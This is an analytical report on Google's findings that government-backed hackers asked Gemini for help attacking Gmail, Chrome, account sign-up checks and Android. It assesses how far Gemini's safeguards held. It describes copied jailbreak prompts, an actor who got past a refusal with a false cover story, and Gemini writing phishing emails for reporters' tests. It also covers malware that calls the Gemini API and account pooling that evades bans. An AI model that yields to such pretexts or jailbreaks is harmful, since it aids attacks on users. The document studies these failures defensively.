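# Threat actors' attempts to use Gemini against Google's own products

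## What did Google examine, and what could it see?

In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers had asked its AI assistant, Gemini, for help attacking Google products. They wanted to deceive Gmail users, steal data, write malware for the Chrome browser and get around the checks on new Google accounts. According to Google, none of these attempts succeeded.

The finding comes from *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a thirty-page study by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the company's unit for tracking hackers and influence campaigns. GTIG combines two older teams, Mandiant Intelligence and the Threat Analysis Group (TAG). Most of the study covers other things attackers asked Gemini to do. The attempts on Google's products take up one point in the summary, one paragraph in the body and some entries in the lists of example requests.

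In 2024, Gemini was a chatbot that answered questions, translated, summarized and wrote code. Google had launched it as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it in February 2024. When the web version ran on a model named Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google wrote on a support page that people in over 230 countries and territories could use the chatbot, and that it worked in more than 40 languages. That model is several generations older than Gemini 4, which Google released in September 2026.

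GTIG's analysis of Gemini covered the web application, the chat service that people open in a browser. Programmers can also call Google's models from their own software through the Gemini API.

### Terms

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or prepares malicious activity online. GTIG uses the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for government-backed hacking groups that engage in spying or destructive attacks. It uses the term information operations (IO) for groups that try to influence online audiences through deceptive, coordinated means, such as networks of fake accounts.

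Phishing means tricking people, usually by message, into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. An infostealer is malware that collects stored data, often from a browser, such as passwords or the cookies that keep a user signed in. Account verification is the set of checks a new account must pass, such as entering a code sent to a phone. These checks barely affect someone opening one account, but they make it expensive to register accounts in bulk.

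A safety response is a reply in which Gemini declines a request or gives only harmless general information. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers often don't need a jailbreak, because many of their questions are dual-use requests, which have ordinary wording and are harmful or harmless depending on who asks and why. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the AI's help than without it. A hacker who gets a script from Gemini gains almost no uplift if a minute's searching would have turned up an equally good one.

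### How GTIG found the prompts

GTIG already tracked government-backed groups and their infrastructure using what Google calls "a wide variety of technical signals". It matched those signals against activity on Google's platforms and so found Gemini use by groups it knew. Analysts, assisted by a large language model, then reviewed the prompts to learn how the groups used AI in their operations and whether any of that use amounted to a new kind of attack.

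Because GTIG started with the attackers, it could notice requests that would otherwise look innocent. Chinese groups used Gemini much as an IT administrator might to save time. One group asked for help troubleshooting Impacket, a toolkit for working with network protocols that also has many legitimate users, and GTIG judged the purpose malicious because of who was asking. North Korean users drafted cover letters and looked up average salaries, as any job seeker might, but GTIG connected this to North Korea's scheme of placing IT workers under false identities at Western companies. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, gave the same account of the method in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025), saying that knowing the groups and their campaigns supplies the context that the prompts lack.

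Interpreting a dual-use prompt therefore depends on correctly identifying who typed it. If GTIG tied the wrong account to a Chinese group, it would count an ordinary administrator's question as preparation for an intrusion. GTIG does not seem to have treated everything as hostile. It judged most of the Russian groups' requests benign, and when a Chinese group pasted in disassembled code for conversion, GTIG wrote that the objective was unclear. But it published no error rate or confidence levels for the account matches, and it did not say which model assisted the analysts or how much of the sorting that model did.

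Google has said little more since then. When a reporter asked in November 2025 how the company monitors Gemini use, a spokesperson answered with a statement about user privacy and a list of product safeguards, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. Outsiders therefore have to take Google's attributions on trust, though the company has an obvious reason to keep quiet, since a group that knew which signals gave it away would change them.

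GTIG also gave no exact dates, writing only of "the period of analysis". A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research ran over the course of 2024, according to *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*.

### How much activity there was

GTIG found that APT groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. It reported the number of APT groups for four of those countries, and the number of IO groups for three of those four.

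| Country | APT groups using Gemini | IO groups using Gemini | What Google reported about volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Over 20 | 3 | With Iran, the highest APT use |
| Iran | Over 10 | 8 | Heaviest APT use; three quarters of all IO prompts |
| North Korea | 9 | None listed | No figure |
| Russia | 3 | 4 | Limited APT use |

The figure in the headline of SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* is the sum of the APT column, which leaves out every country GTIG did not break down. If each of those 16 or more countries had at least one group, the true figure was at least 60.

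The number of groups doesn't show how much they used Gemini. China had about twice as many APT groups in the data as Iran, yet the Iranian groups used Gemini more, and APT42 alone accounted for over 30 percent of the Iranian APT use. The count also depends on how the tracker sorts its evidence, so another company with the same raw data might have counted 15 Chinese groups, or 30. Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) explains that Mandiant and TAG had each kept their own system of names for years. GTIG began to replace both in July 2026. (APT42 is now CALANQUE ION, and the Chinese group APT41 is SPIRE CASTLE.) GTIG also warned in the announcement that exact comparisons between different organizations' groups are rarely possible, because no two organizations see the same things.

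GTIG's omissions matter more for the finding on Google's products. GTIG gave percentages without the total number of prompts or accounts, and it did not count the attempts against Gmail, Chrome or account verification. In its lists of example requests, it linked Gmail phishing and the Chrome infostealer to North Korean groups but did not say how many groups or prompts were involved. It named no country for the attempts on account verification. Its description would fit five failed requests or five hundred, so a reader cannot work out a failure rate or tell whether attacking Google was a regular use of Gemini or a rare one.

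### Google's position

Google runs both Gemini and the products these attackers wanted to abuse, and it employs the people who track them. It can therefore compare a group's requests to Gemini with that group's earlier or later attacks. Other companies that study attackers usually see only one part of what they do. A security firm may find malware on a client's machines without learning what its author asked a chatbot, and an AI developer can read the prompts sent to its model but may never see the attack that follows.

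In the January study's one clear instance, a North Korean group asked Gemini about companies in a range of industries and regions. Some of its questions were about organizations it had already tried to reach with phishing and malware, which Google knew because it had detected and disrupted those campaigns. The follow-up study, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), contains a better example. An Iranian group, which GTIG then called TEMP.Zagros and others call MuddyWater, asked Gemini for help with a script and left its control server's address and an encryption key in it. GTIG used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

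For the requests about Google's own products, GTIG published no such match. It said only in general terms that it had not seen attackers do better against Google's defenses. Google is well placed to know that, but it was assessing its own products, both Gemini's refusals and Gmail's protections. It also described the exchanges in its own words and did not release them.

Google's finding that the danger was real but under control also suited the case it was making to policymakers. The company released the study on 29 January 2025 with policy recommendations, in the collection Google's *AI and security* (2025). The same day, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, cited the study in an essay, Google's *AI and the future of national security*, to argue that "the defenders are still ahead — for now". He also called for trade and export policies that would help American firms outcompete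 China, and for faster government purchasing of digital technology.

The finding could still be right. Google has since published failures of its safeguards, including a case in the November 2025 study where an actor got past a refusal by changing the story in the prompt, and a company trying only to look good would probably have left that out. Outside confirmation would still be valuable, but there is little of it. Researchers at the security firms SentinelOne and Check Point told TechTarget that Google's results matched what they had seen, and SC Media noted the agreement with a 2024 report by Microsoft and OpenAI. This supports the broad picture of attackers using chatbots for routine work, but has no bearing on what Gemini answered when somebody asked how to phish a Gmail user. Google is the only source for that claim about its own products, and press accounts such as Lazzaro (2025),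 in *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks*, and Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI* relayed it on Google's word.

### What lay outside the data

With this method, GTIG could find only groups it already knew, through accounts it could link to them. A hacker who used a new account and an internet connection with no links to earlier operations would have looked like any other user. Careful hackers are therefore likely to be underrepresented, and they may also write better prompts.

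Ordinary criminals are also largely missing. GTIG's analysis of Gemini prompts covered government-backed hackers and influence campaigns. For financially motivated actors, it relied mainly on underground forums, where sellers advertised chatbots without restrictions under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Stolen browser passwords and accounts registered in bulk are staples of ordinary cybercrime, so the people with the most to gain from an infostealer for Chrome or a way around account verification may not have been in the sample.

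GTIG could see little of how threat actors used other companies' models. It detected members of APT43, a North Korean group, visiting several publicly available AI tools. It had little more than a record of these visits, without the prompts it had for Gemini, so it had to guess their purpose from the group's past behavior.

Google found only three Russian APT groups using Gemini, and they used it little. It called the reasons unclear but suggested several. The groups might have avoided Western platforms to escape monitoring, or preferred another Western model. They might also have used AI tools from Russian firms, or run models on their own machines, where no outside company could watch. Gemini activity alone can't distinguish among these explanations, or rule out that Russian hackers had little interest in AI. One clue against a lack of interest is that Russian influence groups asked Gemini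 about tools for building chatbots and working with language models. GTIG took this as a possible sign that they wanted AI on their own infrastructure.

Later evidence shows that at least one Russian group used a model other than Gemini. In June 2025 GTIG found APT28, a Russian government-backed group, using new malware against Ukraine. While running, the malware used a language model to write the commands that it would execute. The model was a version of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the malware reached it through Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. GTIG learned of this from the malware; no search of Gemini prompts would have revealed it. Because the case came after the 2024 research, it cannot establish what Russian groups were doing that year, but the January study would have missed this kind of activity.

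The API was another gap. The November 2025 study also described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that called Gemini through the API to rewrite its own code. By then GTIG was drawing on what it called the "broader threat landscape". The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined Gemini data with GTIG's own research and evidence from Mandiant's work helping organizations respond to attacks. The 16 November 2026 edition covers misuse of non-Google tools as well as Gemini.

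## What help did they seek against Gmail, Chrome, accounts and Android?

Collected from across Google's January study, the full set of requests about its products looks like this:

| Product | What the attackers asked about | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Advanced phishing techniques | North Korea |
| Gmail | Scripts to steal data from compromised accounts | North Korea |
| Gmail | A script to export emails as files | None |
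| Chrome | Converting an infostealer function from Python to Node.js | North Korea |
| Chrome | How a parental-control extension works | North Korea |
| Chrome | Code snippets for an extension | North Korea |
| Google Voice | Getting around its restrictions | North Korea |
| Google accounts | Getting past the checks on new accounts | None |
| Android | Extracting messages, contacts, account data and social media accounts | Iran |

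The two entries about taking mail out of Gmail accounts may describe the same request.

GTIG's lists for China and Russia have no heading for Google products, though a group from either country could have made the requests that GTIG left unattributed. The Chinese groups asked about Microsoft products, including Outlook, Exchange and OneDrive, which probably reflects their targets. Many offices and government agencies run on Microsoft software, while North Korean and Iranian hackers often pursue individual researchers, journalists and activists, who may use personal Gmail accounts.

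### Gmail

Spies usually want the mail itself. But a Gmail account can also help them get into other accounts and systems, because many services send password resets there and the owner's contacts trust messages from it.

The North Korean groups asked about two stages of an attack on Gmail. The first is phishing, which gets the attacker into an account. The second is stealing the account's data, which the attacker prefers to do before anyone notices.

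Human Rights Watch investigated a phishing campaign of this kind and attributed it to the Iranian group APT42. The hackers targeted two of the organization's staff and at least 18 other people who worked on Middle East issues, including journalists, diplomats and politicians.

Google's defenses differ between the stages. Against phishing, it adds dangerous sites to Safe Browsing, which Chrome uses to warn users before opening them. It also alerts Gmail users when it believes government-backed hackers are targeting them, and offers people at high risk stricter sign-in through its Advanced Protection Program. Most of these measures no longer help once an intruder has signed in with the right password, so Google then has to detect the intruder, warn the owner and secure the account again.

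The request for a data-stealing script is therefore the more worrying of the two. It makes little sense unless the group had already broken into Gmail accounts or expected to soon, and GTIG did not say which. Such a script doesn't need a flaw in Gmail, because it works much like a program that backs up a mailbox for its owner.

Iranian hackers had a tool for this stage years before Gemini existed. *New Iranian APT data extraction tool* (Bash, 2022) describes HYPERSCRAPE, which Google's Threat Analysis Group discovered in December 2021 and traced back to at least 2020. The hackers, known as Charming Kitten, ran it on their own computer with a password or session they had already stolen. It copied the victim's inbox, left unread messages marked as unread and deleted Google's security alerts. Google saw Charming Kitten use it on fewer than two dozen accounts, all in Iran, then secured the accounts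 and told the owners. Bash thought the tool was effective but technically unremarkable. It saved messages as EML files, the format someone later asked Gemini to produce.

### Chrome

A thief who copies the right cookie from a browser can sometimes enter an account without the password or verification code. Stealing cookies from Chrome can therefore give access to Gmail and many other services.

In one request, a North Korean group asked Gemini to convert an infostealer function for Chrome from Python to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. GTIG gave no reason for the request, which seems odd at first because translating working code doesn't give it new abilities.

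The most likely explanation is that the group wanted to fit this code into a larger Node.js program, since GTIG wrote of a single function. The computers the group meant to infect may also have mattered. Python code needs Python installed on the victim's machine or bundled with the malware, as it was in PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28 used against Ukraine. Node.js has the same drawback on an ordinary PC, but many software developers already have it installed, and developers hold valuable credentials. The November 2025 edition of Google's tracker includes QUIETVAULT, a JavaScript stealer that takes access tokens for GitHub and npm, two services that programmers use to share code. Rewriting a program may also help it evade antivirus software, which relies partly on recognizing known code.

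A Russian group also asked Gemini to help rewrite publicly available malware in another language, and Google listed code translation in the February 2026 edition among the uses it had seen in activity likely associated with APT41. Attackers making such requests already have the code, so Gemini could mainly save them labor.

The other two Chrome requests were about extensions, small programs that add features to the browser. With the right permissions, an extension can read the pages its user opens. The North Korean group was interested in a parental-control extension, which GTIG did not name. It could record keystrokes and take screenshots, which would also be useful for spying. The group may have hoped to install the extension on a victim's computer or to copy how it worked. The other request, for extension code, would fit the second aim, but GTIG did not say whether the same group made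 it.

North Korean hackers had already used malicious browser extensions to steal email. In 2022 the security firm Volexity described SHARPEXT, an extension that steals mail from Gmail and AOL accounts. Volexity attributed it to a group that overlaps with Kimsuky, a North Korean group with a history of using rogue extensions, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extension* (2022). SecurityWeek added that Volexity had been seeing the extension for over a year in Chrome, Microsoft Edge and the South Korean browser Naver Whale, and that its targets included people in foreign policy and the nuclear sector. ITPro's *North Korean hackers plot Gmail theft attacks via Chrome extension* reported that South Korean and German intelligence agencies later jointly warned that Kimsuky was sending phishing emails to experts on Korea to get a malicious extension into their browsers.

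Another example is from 2024, the year GTIG studied. In June, the security firm Zscaler reported that Kimsuky was using an extension called TRANSLATEXT to bypass email providers' security and read people's inboxes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Google Chrome users* (2024) lists the suspected victims as Chrome users in the United States, South Korea and Europe, particularly researchers on North Korea. The extension posed as Google Translate and consisted of four JavaScript files, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *TRANSLATEXT* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

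Extensions like these work in a browser where the victim has already signed in, so the attacker doesn't have to steal the Gmail password or get past the second login step. Phishing is needed only to get the extension installed. GTIG didn't say which North Korean groups had asked Gemini about extensions. Kimsuky had used them for years, so it would have had less to learn from Gemini than a group with no such tool.

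Google advises people to keep Chrome up to date to protect against North Korean attacks. Google's *Countering threats from North Korea* describes attackers who exploited a flaw in the browser and were still trying to do so days after Google had fixed it. Google added the sites they used to Safe Browsing, alerted the Gmail users they had targeted and recommended a stricter setting called Enhanced Safe Browsing. Blocking the download site helps more than updates do against an infostealer or a rogue extension, which needs no flaw in Chrome if the victim can be talked into installing it. Chrome encrypts saved passwords and cookies, but a program running under the victim's own login can often get them decrypted.

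Threat actors were still interested in browsers after the January study. In November 2025, Google reported that UNC4899, a North Korean group, had used Gemini to research exploits, probably to attack "modern browsers" among other things, though it didn't name Chrome. GTIG disabled the group's accounts.

The following month GTIG saw attackers misuse Gemini's sharing feature, which lets users publish a conversation as a link. The attackers published conversations that looked like ordinary computer advice but led readers to install malware. The malware included ATOMIC, an infostealer for Macs that collects browser data. The attackers did the same with ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok. Google worked to block the content through Safe Browsing and to stop people from advertising it.

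### New accounts and Google Voice

The verification methods at issue were the checks Google makes when someone signs up for an account. GTIG's summary and Fortune (2025) use only the phrase "account verification methods", which a reader could mistake for the login checks on existing accounts. Bypassing login checks would expose somebody's mail, while bypassing sign-up checks gives an attacker a supply of new accounts with no real owner. Hackers can send phishing emails from these accounts and abandon each one when Google closes it, and influence campaigns can use them for invented people. GTIG did not say what these attackers wanted the accounts for.

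A North Korean group asked Gemini about bypassing restrictions on Google Voice, which provides phone numbers that work over the internet. GTIG did not say which restrictions or why. The group might have wanted numbers to receive verification codes for the sign-up checks. The request could also have been related to North Korea's IT worker scheme, since personal Google Voice accounts come with American numbers, which would help a worker pretending to live in the United States.

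By 2026, attackers also wanted AI accounts in bulk. In the May edition of its tracker, Google reported that UNC6201, a group linked to China, had tried to use a script that registers paid AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly handles the whole process, including the text-message code and the CAPTCHA. A group that got it working could use the better models on free trials and replace any banned accounts.

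Anyone could download the script from GitHub, so UNC6201 did not need a model to write it, and GTIG did not say that Gemini or any other model had. GTIG reported only an attempt to use the script, and wrote that it "allegedly" did all this, so GTIG may not have tested it. GTIG also did not specify which company's accounts UNC6201 was after, but in an appendix it gave Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of providers whose sign-up systems such tools exploit.

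UNC5673, another group linked to China, used a relay program to pool multiple Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Practices like these weaken one of Google's main responses to misuse of Gemini, which is to disable the account, because an attacker with another account ready can switch to it. GTIG suggested that AI companies look for the network traces that pooling tools leave so they can find related accounts together.

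Attackers can also avoid registration by stealing access that somebody else pays for. In February 2026, Google described a black market in stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call a model. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) says that GTIG again reported theft of access to paid AI services and cloud computing resources in September.

### Android

Iranian groups asked Gemini how to extract data from Android devices. Text messages often contain login codes, so access to a phone can give an attacker access to accounts on many other services. A phone's contacts show whom the owner knows, which would interest a government that watches its critics. Google found Iranian groups using Gemini to research individual dissidents, but it did not connect that research with the Android questions.

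GTIG listed the Android questions as abuse of a Google product, but as GTIG summarized them, a police examiner or someone moving to a new phone could have asked them too. GTIG didn't say whether the hackers planned to infect phones remotely or already had the phones, and the defenses would differ. Google Play Protect, which detects harmful apps and is on by default on Android devices with Google Play Services, could stop spyware but would help much less against someone holding an unlocked phone.

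In all the 2024 requests, a person asked Gemini a question and then had to act on any answer. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, calls the Gemini API from the infected phone during the attack. The security firm ESET discovered it in February 2026 among files that someone in Argentina had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. An earlier version without Gemini, which ESET named VNCSpy, had appeared there in January.

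PROMPTSPY's main purpose is remote control. If the victim grants it access to Android's accessibility features, its operators can watch the screen and control the phone. The malware can also capture the lock-screen PIN and obstruct attempts to uninstall it. ESET found that Gemini played only a small part, helping to keep the malicious app running.

Many Android phones let a user lock an app in the list of recent apps, which makes it harder to close. The steps vary by manufacturer, so a fixed script that works on one phone may fail on another. PROMPTSPY instead sends Gemini a description of the current screen and carries out the taps it returns, repeating this until Gemini confirms that the app is locked. Each exchange resembles ordinary phone automation and requires no hacking knowledge from Gemini.

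ESET and GTIG differed on whether PROMPTSPY could use Gemini for anything besides locking the app. ESET wrote that the prompt is fixed in the code and cannot be changed. Google reported in May that the fixed part contains only general instructions for operating a phone, and that a separate routine supplies the goal. GTIG concluded that the developers had probably designed PROMPTSPY for other tasks as well. The prompt that ESET published supports GTIG's reading, because it has general instructions followed by a specific goal. But the only goal in it is locking the app, and GTIG did not describe a case in which the malware had given Gemini a different one.

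It is also unclear whether PROMPTSPY ever had a victim. ESET had not seen the malware on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept. But ESET also found traces of a website for distributing it and of a fake bank page, which suggested a plan to steal money from people in Argentina. ESET concluded with medium confidence that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment. Neither company linked the malware to the Iranian groups that had asked about Android.

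Google disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY. Because the malware relies on Google's servers for its AI step, Google can interrupt that step by shutting off the API key. But the operators can send a new key to an infected phone, and the malware's remote control feature does not depend on Gemini. Play Protect matters more for phone owners because it automatically blocks the versions of PROMPTSPY known to Google. Google found no apps containing the malware in its Play store, and ESET wrote that the app had never been there. Victims would have had to install it from the attackers' website.

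## How did Gemini respond, and what does "unsuccessful" mean?

GTIG wrote that the attempts were unsuccessful and that Gemini had written no malware, nor anything else that was likely to help an attack succeed. Instead, Gemini gave the attackers safety-guided content and "generally helpful, neutral advice about coding and cybersecurity". GTIG also said it had not seen threat actors gain new capabilities or get better at bypassing Google's defenses.

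So Gemini did not refuse everything, and GTIG did not say which requests got a flat refusal and which got general advice.

The claim that Gemini produced nothing usable can only apply to the requests about Google's products, because in other cases in Google's January study, Gemini produced material that attackers could plausibly use. It gave a North Korean group several versions of code for recording from a webcam, but the group kept asking, which GTIG took as a possible sign of frustration. Gemini also gave North Korean hackers short pieces of code that check whether a program is running in a virtual machine. Malware makes this check because analysts often open suspicious files in virtual machines. APT42 used Gemini to write and edit phishing material, some of it tailored to an American defense organization.

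The APT42 case also shows a gap in the finding about Google's products. A hacker can ask for a fake conference invitation without mentioning Gmail, then use it against a Gmail user. GTIG would presumably have recorded that request as ordinary phishing help, not as an attempt to abuse a Google product. It did not say who, if anyone, received the text Gemini wrote for APT42.

### The layers of defense

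Google trains Gemini to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that screen for misuse. It can also disable an attacker's account and use what it learned from the attacker to improve the model and the classifiers.

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters how chatbots generally combine the automatic layers (investigation reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). Filters check the prompt first. If it passes, the model decides how to respond, and more filters check the answer before the user sees it. Willner called the models' defenses against fraud "deeply imperfect" because they often reject legitimate requests and answer illegitimate ones.

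Google has described its own layers more fully over time:

| Defense | January 2025 study | Later Google publications |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Safety responses, with no word on whether the model or a filter produced them | Named as protections within the model |
| Classifiers | Not named, though GTIG mentioned "safety filtered" responses | Named from November 2025 |
| Disabling accounts | Only a general statement that Google disrupted groups misusing Gemini | Reported case by case from November 2025 |
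| Learning from misuse | Described as general practice | Reported case by case from November 2025 |

In January, GTIG wrote that lessons from countering attackers inform product development. Google repeated the passage in November and added that the resulting changes can affect both the classifiers and the model. Google's May 2026 post *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company limits misuse of Gemini by using classifiers, building protections into the model and disabling accounts.

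The January study therefore shows that some requests were stopped, but not which layer stopped them. The difference matters because each layer has its own weakness. A trained refusal depends on what the user writes, so it does little against a hacker whose question looks ordinary. Disabling an account works even then, but Google must first identify the hacker, who may already have received useful answers. Improvements to the model come even later and help only against future requests. GTIG has reported many of these improvements but has not given refusal rates from before and after them.

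### Help and refusal in one conversation

GTIG described one failed jailbreak in enough detail to show how Gemini's answers changed. According to Google, a government-backed hacker copied a jailbreak prompt from the internet and added some basic coding tasks. One was to encode text from a file and write it to a program file. Another was to create a tool for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or server with traffic until it stops working.

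For the first task, Gemini supplied Python code that converts data from one text format to another. The hacker then asked for the same code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language, and Gemini gave a safety response. The same group tried another public jailbreak prompt to get the DDoS tool. Gemini declined, and the hacker left the session.

Converting text between formats is a routine programming task, and many free tools do it. It's odd that Gemini supplied the code in one language but refused to supply it in VBScript, since both versions would do the same thing. GTIG did not explain the refusal. A filter may have reacted to VBScript, which malware authors also use (PROMPTFLUX is written in it), or to the conversation as a whole. The refusal probably hindered the hacker little, because translating a short script is easy.

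GTIG could reasonably call this a failed jailbreak, since the hacker wanted more than a format converter. But Gemini still gave the hacker some code, so the conversation would count both as a refusal and as a case where Gemini helped.

The other jailbreak attempts were just as basic. In a handful of cases, GTIG saw attackers paste in public prompts with small changes, for example to request ransomware. Some attackers reworded a request or sent it again. GTIG wrote that these attempts also failed, but described them in less detail.

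### What "unsuccessful" could mean

An attempt to misuse Gemini can fail because Gemini refuses, because its answer is useless, or because no attack follows. A transcript would show a refusal, but someone would have to run the code or assess the advice to find out whether an answer was useless. Google would have to track the hacker afterwards to find out whether an attack followed.

GTIG did not publish any of this evidence for individual requests about Google's products. A figure in Google's study sorts topics of Gemini use by stage of attack, but an entry shows only that somebody asked for help with that topic. The figure includes the webcam code, which Gemini provided, and an attempt to reverse engineer a security product, which GTIG called unsuccessful in the text. It also lists the script for exporting Gmail messages and the conversion of the Chrome infostealer, but this does not show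 whether Gemini provided either one.

The request for a Gmail script is the hardest to reconcile with GTIG's account, because the code isn't difficult and the request could easily pass for one from somebody backing up their own mail. If Gemini produced nothing that could plausibly help an attack, it must have refused, given only general advice or written a script that didn't work. Or GTIG may have considered an ordinary export script neutral coding help. In that case the hacker may have got exactly what they asked for, and "unsuccessful" would mean only that GTIG saw no harm come of it.

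GTIG also wrote that attackers had not become better at bypassing Google's defenses in later attacks. This would still be true if a group that was already breaking into some Gmail accounts had continued at the same rate.

In Google's defense, GTIG stated the overall outcome plainly and addressed both Gemini's answers and the attackers' later results. Publishing transcripts could help attackers by showing them which wordings Gemini refuses and which it accepts. That is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but a weaker one to withhold the outcome of each request, since GTIG could have marked requests as refused, partly answered or fully answered without quoting them. GTIG has since published some prompts, including several from the HONESTCUE malware.

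### When the request looks harmless

GTIG first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025 and described it in February 2026. The malware sends a fixed prompt to Gemini's API and receives the source code of a small program. It then runs that program to download and start another piece of malware.

The published prompts mention neither malware nor victims. One, perhaps a test, is a request for a program that only prints a greeting. Others are requests for a program that downloads and runs something, as many installers and software updaters do. Google judged that HONESTCUE's use of such a prompt was "not malicious in its own right", and that the prompt was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware.

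This judgment is more convincing for some prompts than for others. One version also includes a requirement that the program save nothing to disk. Ordinary software seldom needs this, and it leaves less evidence for investigators. A stricter classifier might catch that version, but it would probably also block some security testers. The simpler download request contains almost no sign of malicious intent for a classifier to detect.

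GTIG identified HONESTCUE by examining malware samples. It did not link them to any known group and suspected that one person or a small team was still testing the idea. Gemini could not have reliably refused the malware's requests based on the prompts alone.

Several of the 2024 requests about Google's products could also have come from ordinary users. A parent might ask how a parental-control extension works, and any web developer might ask for extension code. When the January study came out, Alex Delamotte of SentinelLabs, SentinelOne's research arm, told TechTarget that attackers were readily using the models to generate code that is not inherently malicious, such as the code Chinese hackers requested for accessing Windows event logs. She compared this to professional security testers using open-source code to save time.

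In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that some actors had misrepresented their purpose and obtained help that Gemini had first refused. GTIG said that in one such case the prompts would have been benign if the user's story had been true. Refusing everyone who told such a story would also turn away honest users. GTIG wrote that it was still trying to balance usefulness with security.

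Gemini was less compliant with UNC795, a group based in China. According to Google's February 2026 tracker, the group used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop technical capabilities for its intrusions. The group's activity triggered Gemini's safety systems, and Gemini did not comply with the group's attempts to create capabilities that violated Google's policies. Google disabled the assets associated with the group.

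This is better evidence of refusal than anything GTIG published about the Google-focused requests, because it concerns a named group with a clear record of heavy use. But it covers only the requests that violated policy, and GTIG did not say how many there were. Gemini was probably useful for the rest of the group's work, because the group would be unlikely to have kept using it several days a week if it had refused every request.

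### Independent tests of phishing requests

Outsiders cannot check the 2024 conversations, but they can test whether Gemini will write phishing messages. The British consumer organization Which? did this when the chatbot was still called Bard. Ramsey reported in *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams?* that both Bard and ChatGPT let the testers create scam messages.

For the 2025 investigation, Reuters reporters asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for emails that would deceive older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but the reporters eventually got deceptive emails from all six.

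Gemini's answers were inconsistent, according to Carrier Management. When asked plainly for a phishing email, it wrote one, called it educational, and gave advice on when to send it. On another occasion, it refused one reporter but helped another with a similar request the same day. In other tests, it consistently refused a set of requests that ChatGPT and Meta AI first declined and then granted in new sessions, and it was not among the four chatbots that wrote fake messages from the IRS and major banks.

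Google told Reuters that some of Gemini's answers had violated its policies and that it had retrained the chatbot, but it would not describe the changes. GTIG describes the same cycle of finding misuse and improving the model, but in this case journalists found the problem.

Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who worked with Reuters, also ran a more systematic test with Simon Lermen, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). They gave six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40 prompts each, for a total of 240 exchanges. The prompts fell into four categories of ten, ranging from openly criminal requests to ones that did not mention a crime.

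Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers. It had to count a phishing message as compliance even when the message came with a warning or an educational label. Answers that changed the subject to protection against phishing counted as refusals. GTIG's "safety-guided content" might count as either, depending on whether it included a usable example.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models, including Gemini, complied with at least seven of the ten prompts in at least one category. Heiding and Lermen considered this level of protection insufficient because users can easily retry or slightly change a prompt. Compliance is less concerning in the category that mentioned no crime, since some of those requests could be innocent, such as one for a message from a grandchild in distress who needs money.

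The researchers also sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 (11 percent) clicked on a link. None of the emails came from Gemini, which Heiding had left out because there were few volunteers, so the click rate doesn't measure how persuasive Gemini's emails were.

These tests differ from the 2024 cases. Heiding and Lermen used a newer Gemini model through the API, while GTIG had studied the web application. The testers asked for finished emails to older people, whereas the North Korean hackers had asked about advanced techniques for phishing Gmail users. Gemini could have refused all of those hackers in 2024 and still helped a reporter in 2025. But it answered the reporters so unevenly that its safety training alone is not enough reason to assume it refused the hackers.

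## Did Gemini make the attackers more capable?

In January 2025, Google concluded that Gemini had made attackers more productive but had not given them "novel capabilities". Attackers mainly used it to do research, fix code, and write or translate content. Google's Threat Intelligence Group wrote that AI let them "move faster and at higher volume", and that current language models on their own were unlikely to give attackers breakthroughs.

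GTIG thinks the benefit depends on the attacker's skill. Beginners can use AI to learn, build tools sooner and adopt techniques that others invented. GTIG compared experts' use of AI to the use of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that security testers use to imitate attackers. Metasploit comes with ready-made attacks on known flaws, and Cobalt Strike lets an intruder control infected computers remotely. A good programmer could build the same things, given enough time. The comparison fits GTIG's conclusion but offers little reassurance, because attackers have used both toolkits in many serious intrusions.

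GTIG's narrower claim is that attackers had not become better at bypassing Google's defenses. It does not address whether the same attackers did better against everyone else, including organizations using the Microsoft software that the Chinese groups had asked about.

### Three kinds of uplift

A model can make attackers more capable by giving them new abilities, by helping them work faster and reach more targets, or by letting beginners do an expert's work. GTIG denied only that attackers had gained new abilities. It said explicitly that they were getting faster, and its comment about beginners describes a lower skill threshold.

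Even the denial depends on what counts as new. Infostealers have existed for decades, but someone who couldn't write one last month and can today has gained an ability. GTIG's references to "breakthrough capabilities" suggest it meant techniques nobody had seen before. But in the passage on Google's products, it wrote that attackers had not expanded their capabilities, which seems to include abilities new only to them. If GTIG meant that about attackers in general, it is hard to reconcile with the remark about beginners.

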